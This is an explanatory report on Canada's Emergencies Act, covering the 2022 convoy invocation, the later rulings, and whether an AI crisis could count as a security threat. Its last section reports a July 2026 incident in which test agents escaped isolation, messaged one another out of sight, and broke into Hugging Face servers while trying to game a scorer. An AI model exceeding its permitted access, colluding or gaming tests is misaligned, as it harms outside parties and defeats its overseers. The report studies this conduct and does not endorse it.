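# Canada's 2022 use of the Emergencies Act and what it shows about halting AI

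## The 2022 convoy, the Emergencies Act and the court cases that followed

The Emergencies Act is a 1988 Canadian law that allows the federal cabinet to take special temporary measures during a national emergency. Cabinet first used it in February 2022 to end the Freedom Convoy, a protest in which truckers and their supporters occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked crossings on the border with the United States. A public inquiry later concluded that the government had met the Act's legal threshold, but two federal courts concluded that it had not. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the government's appeal.

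The episode is the only real example of how a Canadian government declares an emergency under the Emergencies Act, what it then orders, and how judges review its actions afterwards. It is therefore the best evidence on whether the government could use the Act to issue an AI halt order, meaning an order that stops an AI system from being trained, run or offered to users. No known court ruling or official analysis applies the Act to AI, so any answer has to come from the text of the statute and from how the inquiry and the courts have interpreted it since 2022. The Supreme Court may change some of those interpretations.

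### Why Parliament replaced the War Measures Act

Before 1988 the federal government's emergency law was the War Measures Act, which Parliament passed on 22 August 1914, at the start of the First World War. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *War Measures Act (Plain-Language Summary)*, the government used the Act in both world wars to suspend the civil liberties of "enemy aliens", with mass arrests and internment, and used it again in 1970.

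The old War Measures Act required very little of the government. Virtual Historian's *The October Crisis, 1970*, a University of Ottawa teaching page, reproduces the text. Under section 2, a proclamation by cabinet was "conclusive evidence" that war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended", existed, and it remained conclusive until cabinet proclaimed that the danger had passed. A judge who doubted that there was an insurrection therefore had nothing to examine. Section 3 let cabinet make whatever orders it deemed necessary because of the danger. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026), in its judgment on the convoy, called the proclamation requirement "not very exacting" and purely formal. Parliament amended the Act in 1960 so that a proclamation had to come before both Houses, which could consider ending it, but the same amendment deemed anything done under the Act not to infringe the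 new Canadian Bill of Rights.

The use of the War Measures Act during the October Crisis of 1970 discredited the law. The Front de libération du Québec, a militant group that wanted Quebec's independence, kidnapped a British diplomat and then a Quebec cabinet minister, and killed the minister. During the crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government proclaimed an apprehended insurrection, and police detained hundreds of people, most of whom were never charged.

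In the decade after the crisis, the security branch of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, carried out unlawful activities that a public inquiry, the McDonald Commission, detailed in its final report of 1981. Alford (2023) traces two statutes to these events: the Emergencies Act and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act of 1984 (CSIS Act), which governs Canada's domestic intelligence agency. The Emergencies Act still takes its definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the CSIS Act.

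In its October 1987 submission to Parliament on the bill that became the Emergencies Act, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association said the 1970 invocation of emergency powers had probably "contributed substantially" to the RCMP's later illegalities. It cited testimony that an RCMP sergeant, Robert Potvin, had given to the McDonald Commission. The testimony supports this suspicion but does not prove it. Still, the submission shows that reformers feared emergency powers would change how the state behaved after the emergency was over.

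The House of Commons Debates on the *Emergencies Act* (1987) record that Perrin Beatty, then minister of national defence, moved second reading of the replacement, Bill C-77, on 16 November 1987. He called the old law "archaic and dangerous", according to Midwestern Newspapers' *Emergencies Act architect Perrin Beatty reflects on first use of legislation*. The civil liberties association welcomed the replacement and accepted that some extraordinary situations need special powers. It particularly approved of the bill keeping in force the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights. The bill became law on 21 July 1988.

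The new law gives its powers to the Governor in Council, which is formally the Governor General acting on cabinet's advice and in practice cabinet. The most important change from the old law is that cabinet can no longer create an emergency in law merely by proclaiming one. It must believe "on reasonable grounds" that an emergency exists and requires special temporary measures. Bill C-77 originally required only that cabinet be "of the opinion" that this was so, and the Federal Court later took the change as a sign that courts would be able to review the decision.

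Other safeguards address particular past episodes. The preamble to the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) makes cabinet's measures subject to parliamentary supervision and the Charter. Section 4, which seems to respond to the wartime camps, rules out any order to detain citizens or permanent residents on the basis of race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age or disability.

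### The four kinds of emergency

Every emergency declared under the Act must be a national emergency as defined in section 3. The situation must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must also either seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians on a scale beyond a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. Finally, it must meet the last-resort requirement, which is that it "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

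The four kinds of emergency in the Act share that test, but each has its own causes, powers and time limit.

| Kind of emergency | What it arises from | Length of a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Fire, flood, drought, storm, earthquake or another natural phenomenon; disease; accident or pollution | 90 days |
| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada, as the CSIS Act defines them | 30 days |
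| International | Intimidation, coercion, or real or imminent serious force or violence, involving Canada and at least one other country | 60 days |
| War | War or other armed conflict, real or imminent, involving Canada or an ally | 120 days |

Cabinet can continue a declaration more than once, each time for no longer than the period in the table, and either cabinet or Parliament can revoke it early. When a declaration ends, every order based on it ends too. The public order emergency, which cabinet declared in 2022, has the shortest limit and is the kind that most resembles the October Crisis.

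### The convoy, 22 January to 23 February 2022

The Federal Court of Appeal observed that the parties to the later litigation agreed on most of the facts of the convoy but disagreed about their legal significance. The chronology below comes from that court's judgment.

On 19 November 2021 the Public Health Agency of Canada announced that from 15 January 2022 truck drivers, until then exempt from the vaccine requirement for travellers, would have to be fully vaccinated against COVID-19 to enter the country. A convoy of protesting truckers left Prince Rupert, British Columbia, on 22 January and gathered supporters as it crossed the country. It reached Ottawa on 28 January with thousands of protesters and hundreds of vehicles, many of them large transport trucks, and brought downtown and the area around Parliament to a standstill.

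Many of the participants were peaceful, but the occupation subjected the people who lived and worked there to truck horns, fireworks and exhaust fumes that seeped into buildings. There were also reports of harassment, intimidation and assault. Between 30 January and 2 February the protesters began to put up structures and declared that they would stay until governments lifted every COVID-19 mandate. The city's police were badly outnumbered. On 2 February their chief said that "there may not be a policing solution", and the next day the mayor asked the provincial and federal governments for more resources. He declared a municipal state of emergency on 6 February.

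Canada Unity, one of the organising groups, presented a "memorandum of understanding" under which the convoy would leave if a joint committee, formed with the Senate and the Governor in Council, took over functions of government. The Federal Court later accepted the memorandum as evidence that some of those involved were trying to interfere with the democratic process.

Meanwhile similar protests closed or obstructed border crossings in four provinces.

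| Crossing | Disruption began | Access restored |
|---|---|---|
| Coutts, Alberta | 29 January | 15 February |
| Ambassador Bridge, Windsor, Ontario | 6 February | 13 February |
| Blue Water Bridge, Sarnia, Ontario | 8 February | 14 February |
| Emerson, Manitoba | 10 February | 16 February |
| Peace Bridge, Ontario | 12 February | 14 February |
| South Surrey, British Columbia | 12 February | 15 February |

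The three Ontario bridges, which are the country's three busiest crossings, were all open again by 14 February, before any order had been made under the Emergencies Act. Police cleared protesters from the Ambassador Bridge two days after a court granted an injunction against the blockade. These dates are evidence that the government did not meet the last-resort requirement, but they do not settle the question, because the provinces' requests for help are evidence that it did. Alberta asked for federal equipment and personnel on 5 February, reporting that the RCMP had exhausted its local and regional options at Coutts, and Manitoba's premier asked for "urgent and immediate" federal action on 11 February.

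On 7 February an intelligence bureau of the Ontario Provincial Police described the convoy as a "threat to national security", and an Ontario court issued a ten-day injunction to silence the horns. Over the next three days the convoy in Ottawa numbered about 418 vehicles. Almost a quarter of them had children on board, which made police more cautious. Participants and supporters tried to overwhelm the city's emergency services with calls. A crowdfunding site took in donations, most of them from the United States. Ontario declared a province-wide emergency on 11 February, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau discussed the blockades with the American president.

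The federal decision took four days. The Incident Response Group, a body of ministers and senior officials that advises the prime minister in a crisis, met on 10, 12 and 13 February. On the 13th the full cabinet discussed the Act and left the final choice to Trudeau. He had a memorandum from the acting head of the public service recommending its use. On 14 February, with about 500 trucks and other vehicles still in downtown Ottawa, the Governor General accepted Trudeau's recommendation and issued the Proclamation declaring a public order emergency. Earlier that day, police at Coutts had arrested eleven people and seized a cache of weapons.

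The Proclamation gave five grounds. The first was the continuing blockades, together with their links to threats or acts of serious violence for a political or ideological purpose, a phrase close to one part of the CSIS Act's definition of a threat. The next three were economic:

- harm to an economy still recovering from the pandemic
- harm to relations with trading partners, chiefly the United States
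- a breakdown in the supply of essential goods

The fifth item on the list was the potential for more unrest and violence. Most of the list dealt with trade and supply, although the kind of emergency cabinet had declared depends on threats to security.

Two sets of orders followed on 15 February. The Emergency Measures Regulations banned taking part in any public assembly that might reasonably be expected to lead to a breach of the peace by seriously disrupting trade or movement, interfering with critical infrastructure, or supporting serious violence. They also banned travel to such an assembly, with some exemptions, and banned giving or collecting property to help it. Parliament Hill and other government buildings became protected places. Police needed tow-truck operators' heavy equipment to move the trucks. The operators could now be legally required to provide their services, and the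 government had to pay them reasonable compensation. Breaking the Regulations was an offence that could lead to prison.

The Emergency Economic Measures Order (the Economic Order) required banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and other financial firms to freeze and report any assets they held for a "designated person". A designated person was anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in an activity that the Regulations banned. Financial firms froze about 257 accounts.

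After that the protest lost momentum and people began to leave. From 17 to 21 February, local police in Ottawa dismantled the street blockades, removed 115 vehicles and arrested 196 people, 110 of whom faced charges. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February. The motion was before the Senate when the government revoked the Proclamation on 23 February, which also ended the Regulations and the Economic Order. The emergency had lasted nine of a possible thirty days.

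### The inquiry and the litigation

Canadian Frontline Nurses, a group opposed to vaccine mandates, and one of its directors filed the first legal challenge on 17 February 2022, before the streets were clear. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association filed a day later, followed by the Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity that litigates over constitutional freedoms, and, on 23 February, by four men who had taken part in the Ottawa protest. The Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal* (2026) reports that two of the four, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, had had their bank accounts frozen. The government asked the Federal Court to dismiss the cases, arguing that the emergency was over and a ruling would have no practical effect. The judge, Richard Mosley, refused, reasoning that if courts never ruled on a declaration once it had ended, a later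 government could take similar measures with no guidance on whether they were lawful. Because declarations under the Act may last only weeks, judicial review would be of little use if courts could not rule after they ended.

The Public Order Emergency Commission, an inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau of the Ontario Court of Appeal, heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers and published its five-volume *Report of the Public Inquiry into the 2022 Public Order Emergency* (2023) on 17 February 2023. In a statement released with the report, Rouleau concluded that the government had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act. In January 2024 Mosley ruled the other way for the Federal Court (2024 FC 42). He found that the decision to issue the Proclamation was unreasonable and beyond the powers in the Act, that the Regulations infringed the Charter's protection of free expression,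 and that the Economic Order infringed its protection against unreasonable search and seizure. On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026 FCA 6) dismissed every appeal. Its three judges agreed unanimously that the protests, however disruptive, "fell well short of a threat to national security", as quoted in Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026). On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court gave the government leave to appeal, and gave the civil liberties association and the constitution foundation leave to cross-appeal. As is usual, it published no reasons.

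Leave to appeal does not overturn the two rulings against the government, and the courts' readings of the Act remain the law unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise. The Commission's conclusion has persuasive weight but no legal force. A cabinet that wanted to use the Act now, against an AI system or anything else, would have to meet the test as the Federal Court of Appeal has stated it.

That could change on several points. The issues listed in the registry's summary on the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) include which principles courts should apply when they review a proclamation, and whether the emergency measures limited Charter rights without justification. The government's main complaint, which concerns the first issue, is that the lower courts judged cabinet in hindsight and substituted their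 own view of what was reasonable.

Another issue on the list is whether the Governor in Council and cabinet are legally interchangeable for the purposes of judicial review. The government had argued in the lower courts that the Federal Courts cannot review cabinet's decisions because cabinet exists only by constitutional convention. The Federal Court of Appeal called that argument "entirely devoid of merit", since cabinet in fact exercises the power. The government raised the argument while resisting the use of evidence from the Commission's hearings, including the prime minister's testimony, so the issue bears on how much judges may learn about how ministers reached a decision.

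The Supreme Court of Canada looks unlikely to rule before the second half of 2027, because filings run into May and the court has not fixed a hearing date. The registrar's letter of 28 October 2026, the latest docket entry as of early November, gives the government until 23 November 2026 to file its notice of appeal and until 1 February 2027 to file its factum, the written argument. Outsiders who want to intervene must apply by 1 March. The respondents' factums, which also set out the cross-appeals, are due on 30 March, and the government's reply to the cross-appeals is due on 13 April. Interveners who win permission have until 10 May to file.

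### Four imagined AI crises

The convoy consisted of people with a stated political demand, in vehicles that police could tow. In an AI crisis, there might be nobody behind it who intends harm, the harm might not have happened yet, or the machines might all be outside Canada. Each of these differences is relevant to some of the Act's wording, and the four hypothetical cases below treat them separately.

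1. Runaway agents. A company in Canada runs AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, in a Canadian data centre. The agents begin to attack computer systems outside the company, though nobody meant them to. The harm is real and the machines are within reach of Canadian authorities, but no person has a motive.

2. Deliberate attack. A group with a political aim uses an AI model to attack the systems that control electricity or water supplies. The model is a tool here, and the people using it intend the damage.

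3. Foreseen danger. No harm has occurred. The government has credible warnings that a system which a developer is about to train or run in Canada could escape human control, and cabinet has to decide whether to act on a prediction.

4. Foreign service. The harmful system runs on computers in another country and reaches Canadians over the internet. Canadian police cannot walk into the building and switch it off, so any order would have to work on the foreign operator from a distance or on the Canadian companies that connect people to the service.

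## What counts as a threat to the security of Canada

Cabinet can declare a public order emergency only if the emergency arises from "threats to the security of Canada". The Emergencies Act borrows its definition of that phrase from section 2 of the CSIS Act, where it was written to set out what the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) may investigate. The part of the definition that the government relied on in 2022 requires "serious violence". This was a problem because the convoy protests had caused much disruption and economic loss but little proven violence.

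### The four limbs and the exclusion for lawful protest

The definition has four parts, which lawyers call limbs, and an activity that fits any one of them is a threat. The official text, Department of Justice Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985), lists them in this order:

1. Espionage or sabotage. It must be against Canada or harmful to Canada's interests. Activities that aim at espionage or sabotage, or support it, also count.
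2. Foreign-influenced activities. They must take place in Canada or relate to it, harm its interests, and be "clandestine or deceptive or involve a threat to any person".
3. Serious violence. This limb covers activities that aim at or support "acts of serious violence against persons or property", or threats of such acts. The purpose must be a political, religious or ideological objective, in Canada or in a foreign state.
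4. Overthrow of the government. This covers activities that aim to undermine the constitutional system of government by covert unlawful acts, or that are meant to lead in the end to its violent destruction or overthrow.

The limbs set different tests. Sabotage requires neither violence against people nor a political aim. The serious-violence limb requires a political, religious or ideological aim, but it can apply before anyone is hurt, because it covers support for a threat of violence as well as violence itself. In the Government of Canada's *Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency* (2024), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, CSIS calls the serious-violence limb "terrorism and violent extremism" and the overthrow limb "subversion".

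The definition excludes "lawful advocacy, protest or dissent" unless it occurs in conjunction with an activity that one of the limbs covers. A lawful march on its own is therefore not a threat. An unlawful blockade falls outside this exclusion, but it is a threat only if it fits one of the limbs.

By the time the convoy litigation reached the Federal Court of Appeal, nobody disputed that serious violence was the only relevant limb. The overthrow limb could conceivably have applied, because the organising group Canada Unity had proposed a committee to take over functions of government. The Government of Canada's *Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency (DEDC)* (2022), a set of CSIS briefing notes from April 2022, refers to both limbs in its section on the convoy. The government nevertheless defended the Proclamation on serious violence alone.

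### Why Parliament borrowed an intelligence agency's definition

Parliament borrowed the definition because it was recent and had already been debated at length. Perrin Beatty, the minister who sponsored the Emergencies Act, defended the choice on those grounds in the House of Commons in November 1987. In March 2022 he told a parliamentary committee, in testimony quoted on openparliament.ca, that the drafters had chosen the CSIS Act's threshold "because of the care that had gone into writing it". He added that the definition protected Canadians' rights and specifically provided for lawful protest. The old War Measures Act had left "insurrection" undefined, so a detailed definition that Parliament had recently examined was an obvious remedy.

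The drawback is that CSIS now uses these words to decide what it may investigate, while cabinet uses the same words to decide whether it may take emergency powers. In 2022 the two came to different conclusions. In its closing submissions to the Commission, the Canadian Constitution Foundation treated CSIS's view as proof that the government had not met the requirement. The government replied that this would in effect give CSIS the authority to declare an emergency. Rob Stewart, deputy minister of public safety during the protests, similarly told the inquiry that CSIS used different criteria from his department's and that ministers had decided the threshold was met (Canadian Press, 2022).

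In court, the government argued that the same words can mean different things in laws with different purposes. It said that CSIS gathers intelligence, while cabinet in an emergency controls public assemblies and compels people to provide essential services.

The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the argument. It pointed out that no party had claimed that CSIS's opinion bound cabinet. Parliament could have left the phrase undefined, as it did in a 2004 law on transferring prisoners between countries, or written a new definition that included economic threats. It instead adopted the CSIS Act's definition, as it has done in nine other federal statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Citizenship Act. The judges reasoned that if the meaning changed with the context, the same words could have as many as eleven meanings.

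The court also asked why cabinet should face an easier test than CSIS. CSIS needs a warrant to take measures against a threat if those measures would limit someone's Charter rights, and it can never detain anyone. Once cabinet has declared a public order emergency, it can restrict assemblies and travel and create criminal offences without asking a judge first. This seems to be the court's strongest point. It suggests that any difference in meaning between the two statutes should make cabinet's test harder to meet, though it does not prove that the words must mean exactly the same thing in both. The court said the government never explained precisely how the context of the Emergencies Act changed the meaning.

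### The government's case for serious violence

The government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the protests involved activities in support of serious violence, or threats of it, for a political or ideological purpose. The purpose was easy to show because the protesters openly wanted governments to drop their COVID-19 rules. On violence, the Proclamation described the blockades as "carried on in conjunction with" activities directed toward serious violence. The same words appear in the legal definition of a threat, which excludes lawful protest unless it is carried on in conjunction with such activities. Under this wording, the government did not need to claim that parking a truck was itself violent, as long as it could connect the blockades to people who were planning or threatening violence.

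The government set out its reasons in the section 58 explanation, a document it had to give Parliament after the declaration. Its case had four main premises, two about violent people and two about the blockades.

The best evidence of a security threat was the weapons at Coutts, Alberta. On the day of the Proclamation, police seized 14 firearms, a large supply of ammunition, high-capacity magazines and body armour there. Four of the eleven people they arrested were charged with conspiracy to commit murder. The Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument*, part of the government's application to the Supreme Court, describes intelligence that individuals at the blockade were plotting to kill RCMP officers. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that Coutts was a clear instance of threats of serious violence, but it was the only one the judges could find. Police had also just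 dealt with it under ordinary criminal law, and the Federal Court noted that the situation "had been resolved when the Act was invoked".

The government's next premise was that there were extremists in the crowd, which would have helped to connect Coutts with the rest of the country. Some of the body armour bore the insignia of Diagolon, which the government described as an extremist group. Diagolon's founder, Jeremy MacKenzie, had come to the Ottawa protest after police arrested him in January and found firearms, prohibited magazines and body armour at his home. Some protesters displayed swastikas or wore yellow stars. More broadly, CSIS had noted increasingly violent calls for the arrest and execution of public figures in its public report for 2020.

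Still, the presence of extremists is weak evidence of a plan for violence, and the government was cautious about it in its own documents. The section 58 explanation mentioned bomb threats to Vancouver hospitals and suspicious packages sent to members of Parliament in Nova Scotia, but said nobody had yet established a link to the convoy. It also said the protests "could" increase support for violent extremism. In its final memorandum to the prime minister, the Privy Council Office, the department that supports him and cabinet, reported "no current evidence of significant implications by extremist groups or international sponsors".

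The third premise was that blocking critical infrastructure can be as dangerous as damaging it. Protesters had closed or obstructed border crossings, tried to impede access to Ottawa's airport and threatened to blockade railway lines. The government argued that making a bridge unusable should count as serious violence against property because it endangers people in the same way as damaging the bridge.

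Finally, the government relied on the economic harm. The Ambassador Bridge alone carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States, worth more than $390 million a day, according to the Attorney General of Canada. In its section 58 explanation, the government also warned that closed crossings could lead to shortages of medicine, food and fuel. Most of the financial harm was real, but the shortages were largely a prediction. At the blockade in Emerson, Manitoba, protesters appear to have let medical supplies and livestock through.

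The government asked the court to consider these threats together. But the claims of harm to infrastructure and the economy could strengthen the case only if such harm counts as violence. If it does not, the case rests only on Coutts, the extremists and some general reports of harassment, intimidation and assault.

### What happened to the men charged at Coutts

The prosecutions did not prove a plot to murder police officers. Two of the four men charged with conspiracy to commit murder, Christopher Lysak and Jerry Morin, pleaded guilty to firearms offences in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge against them. The other two, Anthony Olienick and Chris Carbert, went to trial in Lethbridge, Alberta. In August 2024 a jury acquitted both of conspiracy to commit murder but convicted them of mischief and possessing weapons for a dangerous purpose. It also convicted Olienick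 of possessing a pipe bomb. The judge sentenced each to six and a half years in prison.

These verdicts have only a limited bearing on whether cabinet acted lawfully. A court reviewing the Proclamation looks at what cabinet knew on 14 February 2022, two years before the jury decided. An acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the conspiracy beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard than reasonable grounds to believe. The weapons convictions support the view that there was a real danger at Coutts, but the conspiracy was the most serious allegation in the government's case, and the jury did not accept it.

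### What CSIS concluded and what its director advised

CSIS never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada. Its director, David Vigneault, told the Commission's lawyers in an interview that he had felt obliged to convey this position clearly, and he confirmed it at a closed hearing. The Canadian Press reported that he had seen no signs of foreign interference either.

He nevertheless told Prime Minister Justin Trudeau on 13 February that invoking the Act "was indeed required", according to CTV News' *Invoking Emergencies Act was indeed required*. National Observer's *CSIS director supported decision to invoke Emergencies Act, inquiry hears* (2022) also reported his testimony that he supported the decision even though the blockades did not meet the service's strict definition. CSIS also warned ministers on 13 February that using the Act could push protesters toward violence,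 according to a document shown at the inquiry and reported in CTV News' *CSIS warned Emergencies Act would radicalize protesters and push them toward violence*.

These positions are compatible. Vigneault may have thought that the definition was wider when cabinet applied it, or simply that the country needed the emergency powers. Neither view helps the government much now, because the Federal Court of Appeal has rejected the wider reading and the Act does not let cabinet declare a public order emergency just because the powers would be useful.

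The courts treated CSIS's assessment as important but not conclusive, since cabinet had other sources of information. Richard Mosley, the Federal Court judge, held that it deserved "some weight". The Federal Court of Appeal held that it should have carried "substantial weight", because investigating such threats is one of the agency's main jobs. Cabinet could have asked for a second opinion. The head of the public service did request another threat assessment on 14 February, but the government issued the Proclamation before anyone had prepared one.

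The legal analysis in the memorandum to the prime minister was thin. It referred to unrest across the country that might give the movement momentum and harm social cohesion, national unity and Canada's international reputation. The Privy Council Office thought that this met the definition, "though this conclusion may be vulnerable to challenge". The court found it remarkable that the memorandum did not discuss any specific risk of serious violence.

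### How serious the violence must be

Neither statute defines "serious violence". The government argued that it meant anything beyond minor violence such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. Mosley set a higher minimum, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed. Under their reading, violence against people must reach at least the level of "bodily harm", which the Criminal Code defines as an injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is "more than merely transient or trifling". Mosley did accept the government's point that the violence need not endanger life or cause severe psychological damage.

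The appeal judges thought that the government's interpretation gave the word "serious" almost no effect. They looked to criminal law, partly because breaking an emergency order can be a crime. Their examples included the definition of terrorist activity, since the serious-violence provision seems to have been aimed mainly at terrorism. Some of the examples require *serious* bodily harm, which is more than the minimum the court adopted. The judges did not need to decide whether the true threshold is higher, so their ruling sets only a minimum.

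Bodily harm is not an especially demanding standard on its own. The government lost on this point mainly because it had little evidence that anyone outside Coutts was planning or threatening to injure people. The court described the other reports of harassment, intimidation and assault as vague.

The Commission found that the government met the Act's threshold, which implies that cabinet could reasonably believe there was a threat of serious violence, even though CSIS disagreed. For now, however, the law sets bodily harm as the minimum.

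### Damage to property and blocked infrastructure

Damage to property can qualify even if nobody is hurt. This part of the definition covers serious violence against "persons or property", and Mosley accepted that this could include the Criminal Code offences of destroying or damaging property. His example was damage to critical infrastructure that cuts off the energy people need to heat homes and run industries. The Federal Court of Appeal cited the example with approval. The violence must still be serious, so minor vandalism would presumably not be enough. The person responsible must also have a political, religious or ideological aim.

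The blockades did not qualify, because their effect on property was to stop people from using bridges and roads for a time. The harm the government described was lost trade, damage to Canada's reputation with investors and possible shortages. According to the Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre (ACLRC, 2024), Mosley recognised that such effects might fall within a "broader sense" of national security. But he found that the economic harm, though "very real and concerning", was not serious violence or a threat of it.

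The appeal court worried that if making infrastructure unusable were serious violence, as the government argued, a government could treat protesters who block a pipeline, a railway line or the entrance to a nuclear plant as a threat to national security. The court found nothing in the definition, or in the debates when Parliament adopted it, to suggest that such economic disruption could justify an emergency. In its view, Parliament had required serious violence so that economic concerns, especially speculative ones, would not override the freedoms of assembly and expression.

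The ruling is less clear about infrastructure that someone disables without breaking it. The court concluded that serious violence to property does not extend to "purely economic consequences or speculative disruption of essential goods and services". If somebody shut down a power station without physically damaging it and homes lost their heating in winter, the consequences would be neither purely economic nor speculative, and they would be the same as in Mosley's example. But the court also rejected the general argument that making infrastructure unusable amounts to damaging it. A later court could plausibly rule either way, which matters for attacks that people carry out with software, including AI.

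### The government's appeal and the proposal to drop the definition

The Attorney General of Canada takes the broader view of the ruling. In the memorandum of 17 March 2026 that asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government says that, under the ruling, serious violence against property "could not include acts rendering critical infrastructure unusable". It argues that, on the lower courts' approach, a complete blockade of Canada's ports could not count as serious violence even if it interrupted supplies of medicine, food and fuel. The government also objects that the bodily-harm minimum imposes a criminal-law standard on an emergency decision, and that the courts' approach as a whole leaves the Act with little use short of war or insurrection.

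The port example is a good one because actual shortages of medicine would endanger people in a way that lost trade does not. It is also stronger than the government's case in 2022, when the shortages it described were mostly possibilities. The memorandum points out that the legislative committee on the bill discussed a port blockade as a potential threat to national security. That is some evidence of how people understood the bill at the time, but it carries less weight than the words Parliament enacted. The court referred to the debates over the original CSIS Act definition, so the court and the memorandum rely partly on different parliamentary records. The government has told the Supreme Court that it intends to argue the meaning of these terms on the appeal.

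Parliament could also settle the matter. The Commission recommended removing the CSIS Act definition from the Emergencies Act and writing a modern definition of a public order emergency. The Federal Court of Appeal made no recommendation, but it agreed with Mosley that if the definition does not adequately cover economic and other harms, it is up to Parliament, not the courts, to change it.

Deleting the borrowed definition without replacing it would make a declaration easier to defend. The appeal court observed that the government might well have met the test in 2022 if the phrase "threats to the security of Canada" had been undefined. The wording of any replacement would therefore determine how much protection protesters kept and which new kinds of danger the Act could cover. The government responded to the Commission in Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public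 Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*, but the borrowed definition was still in force when the appeal court ruled in January 2026.

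## Whether an AI crisis would be a threat to the security of Canada

Of the four imagined AI crises, only the deliberate attack clearly fits the definition of "threats to the security of Canada". The others fit less clearly, mainly because most of the definition depends on what somebody is trying to achieve, and an AI system can do serious harm without anybody intending it.

### What each limb requires

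The official text from the Department of Justice Canada refers to "activities" without specifying who must carry them out. Two parts of the definition cover activities "within or relating to Canada", so the people or machines involved can be abroad.

| Limb | Who must be acting | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage or sabotage | Anyone | None stated, though sabotage normally implies intent | Harm to Canada or its interests, with or without violence |
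| Foreign-influenced activities | Anyone under foreign influence | None stated | Harm to Canada's interests, by secret or deceptive means or with a threat to a person |
| Serious violence | Anyone | Political, religious or ideological | Serious violence against people or property, or support for it or a threat of it |
| Overthrow of the government | Anyone | To undermine or overthrow the constitutional system | Covert unlawful acts, or violence in the end; the attempt need not succeed |

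Applied to the four cases, these requirements give the following results.

| Case | Espionage or sabotage | Foreign-influenced | Serious violence | Overthrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents | Doubtful: the damage may match, but nobody intends it | Does not fit: the company and its machines are in Canada | Does not fit: there is no political aim | Does not fit: the system of government is not the target |
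| Deliberate attack | Fits: the group means to disable essential services | Doubtful: it depends on foreign involvement | Fits if people are hurt or equipment is damaged; doubtful if systems only stop working | Doubtful: it depends on the group's aim |
| Foreseen danger | Does not fit: the developer is not preparing sabotage | Does not fit, unless a foreign power is secretly involved | Does not fit: there is no violent or political aim | Does not fit: there is no plan against the government |
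| Foreign service | Doubtful: it depends on what the operator intends | Doubtful: "foreign influenced" has no definition | Doubtful: it needs both violence and a political aim | Does not fit, unless the operator is working against the system of government |

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The runaway-agents case has a close precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI.

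OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

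The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to attempts to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Neither account gives any sign of a political aim or a wish to do damage. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

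This evidence has limits. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable, and let the company redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that they also concentrated on the week of the attack. The finding on motive is still fairly secure, because it rests on more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning and agrees with what the victim saw.

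### Software that nobody directed

In its summary of the incident, OpenAI referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The serious-violence limb covers activities "directed toward" violence, but this arguably does not require a human to direct them, since the phrase could describe where an activity is heading. The overthrow limb gives this reading some support, because it covers activities "directed toward or intended ultimately to lead to" the violent end of the system of government. If "directed toward" already meant "intended", the second phrase would add little.

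But this argument addresses only half of the serious-violence limb. The violence must also be "for the purpose of achieving a political, religious or ideological objective", and someone or something must have that purpose. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) is a further reason for caution because the judges compared this limb with the Criminal Code's definition of terrorist activity, which covers only intentional acts.

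A court could decide a case like Hugging Face without ruling on whether software can have a purpose, because any purpose the agents had was to pass a test, which is not a political objective. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and one described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". That is evidence of something like knowledge that the act was not allowed, but a burglar has the same knowledge, and it does not make burglary political violence.

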